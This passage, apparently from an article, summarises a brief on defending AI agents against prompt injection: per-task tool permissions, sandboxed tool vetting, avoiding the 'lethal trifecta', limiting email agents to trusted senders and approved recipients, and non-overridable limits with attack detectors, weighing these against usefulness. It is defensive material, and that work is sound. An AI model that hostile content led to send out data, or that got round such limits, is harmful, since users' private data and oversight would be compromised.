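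- Users can allow or refuse particular tools for each task, and grant access to sensitive information only once.
- Developers can offer a directory of vetted tools, and test anything else in a sandbox before giving it access to real data.
- For riskier uses, an agent should lack at least one part of the "lethal trifecta", such as access to private data.
- An email agent can be limited to trusted senders, part of the inbox or approved recipients.

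The brief also recommends limits on tools and actions that nothing in the model's context can override, with attack detectors as an additional layer. It gives no measurements of how much protection each step provides. But these limits are much easier to introduce than labels on every web page, and a company can apply many of them to the agents it already uses.

These systems involve the same compromise between safety and usefulness. The Forum suggests that agents could receive a permission only when they need it and lose it immediately afterwards, but notes that this works poorly for recurring tasks, such as updating a calendar from the inbox every day. A list of approved recipients would also have stopped the agent from emailing the auditor. Requiring the user to add the new address personally is reasonable for a confidential report, but most people would probably switch the restriction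 off if they had to do the same for a lunch invitation.
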